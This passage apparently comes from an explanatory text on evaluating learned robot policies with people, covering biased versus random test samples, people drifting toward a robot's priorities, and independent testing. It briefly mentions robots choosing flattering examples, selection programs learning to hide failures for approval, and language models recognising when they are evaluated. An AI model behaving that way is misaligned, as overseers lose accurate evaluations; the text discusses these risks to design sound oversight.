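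The bound does not apply to examples a program has chosen for a purpose. A person could watch P23's agent 300 times with food and water on adjacent corners and never see a fault, although the agent fails in a third of all placements. Chosen examples can also overstate the failure rate. The adversarial search by Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta found 174 failures in 200 tests of a cart balancing a pole, but this does not mean the policy fails 87% of the time in ordinary use.

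If the program records how likely it was to choose each situation, a person can correct for those choices by giving less weight to the situations the program favoured. This works only if every situation that can occur in use had some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, the person needs a separate random sample. Chosen examples are better for finding faults and teaching the person about the robot, while random ones are better for estimating how often the robot fails.

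### Stopping for the wrong reason

A person can predict a robot's behaviour perfectly even when the robot doesn't do what they want. After watching the arm go round the table for several days, the person with the cup may come to see the long route as normal. They would then pass any prediction test, and a closed-loop teaching program would record the lesson as a success. Metrics that compare a person's reward with a robot's have the same weakness, because the score rises whether the robot has learned what the person wants or the person has adopted the robot's priorities.

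As a precaution, the person can write down what they want the robot to do in each test situation, and what they expect it to do, before seeing it act.

| Robot did what they wanted | Robot did what they expected | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Count the case towards stopping |
| Yes | No | Keep the specification and show more examples |
| No | Yes | Find and repair the fault, even though it no longer surprises anyone |
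| No | No | Find out whether the specification, the training or the person's understanding is at fault |

If the person's wishes may have drifted, they can compare their answers with those they gave before the first round. Someone who knows the task but has never watched the robot could also judge some of the cases.

A robot that chooses its own examples may make itself look better than it is, even without any intention to deceive. With a learner model, the robot shows cases where the person's prediction is probably wrong, so it may leave out a failure that, according to the model, the person already expects. If a designer rewarded the selection program for getting approval, it would learn to avoid cases that make the robot look bad. Even examples chosen without seeking approval can inspire too much trust, as Huang and colleagues found with critical states.

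A separate program, or a person with no stake in the result, should choose the final tests by drawing situations at random and keeping them from both the robot and whoever revises the specification. This tester can also add the saved counterexamples and some results from an independent failure search, but should report these separately because only the random cases can be used to estimate the failure rate.

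The policy may also behave differently when it is being inspected. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading language models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance.

For this reason, some of the random cases should come from recordings of the robot's ordinary work. These would also show whether its surroundings or the person's wishes have changed since the last revision. Little established guidance exists on how to do this. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, concludes that researchers do not yet understand well how to assess alignment while people and systems continue to interact.
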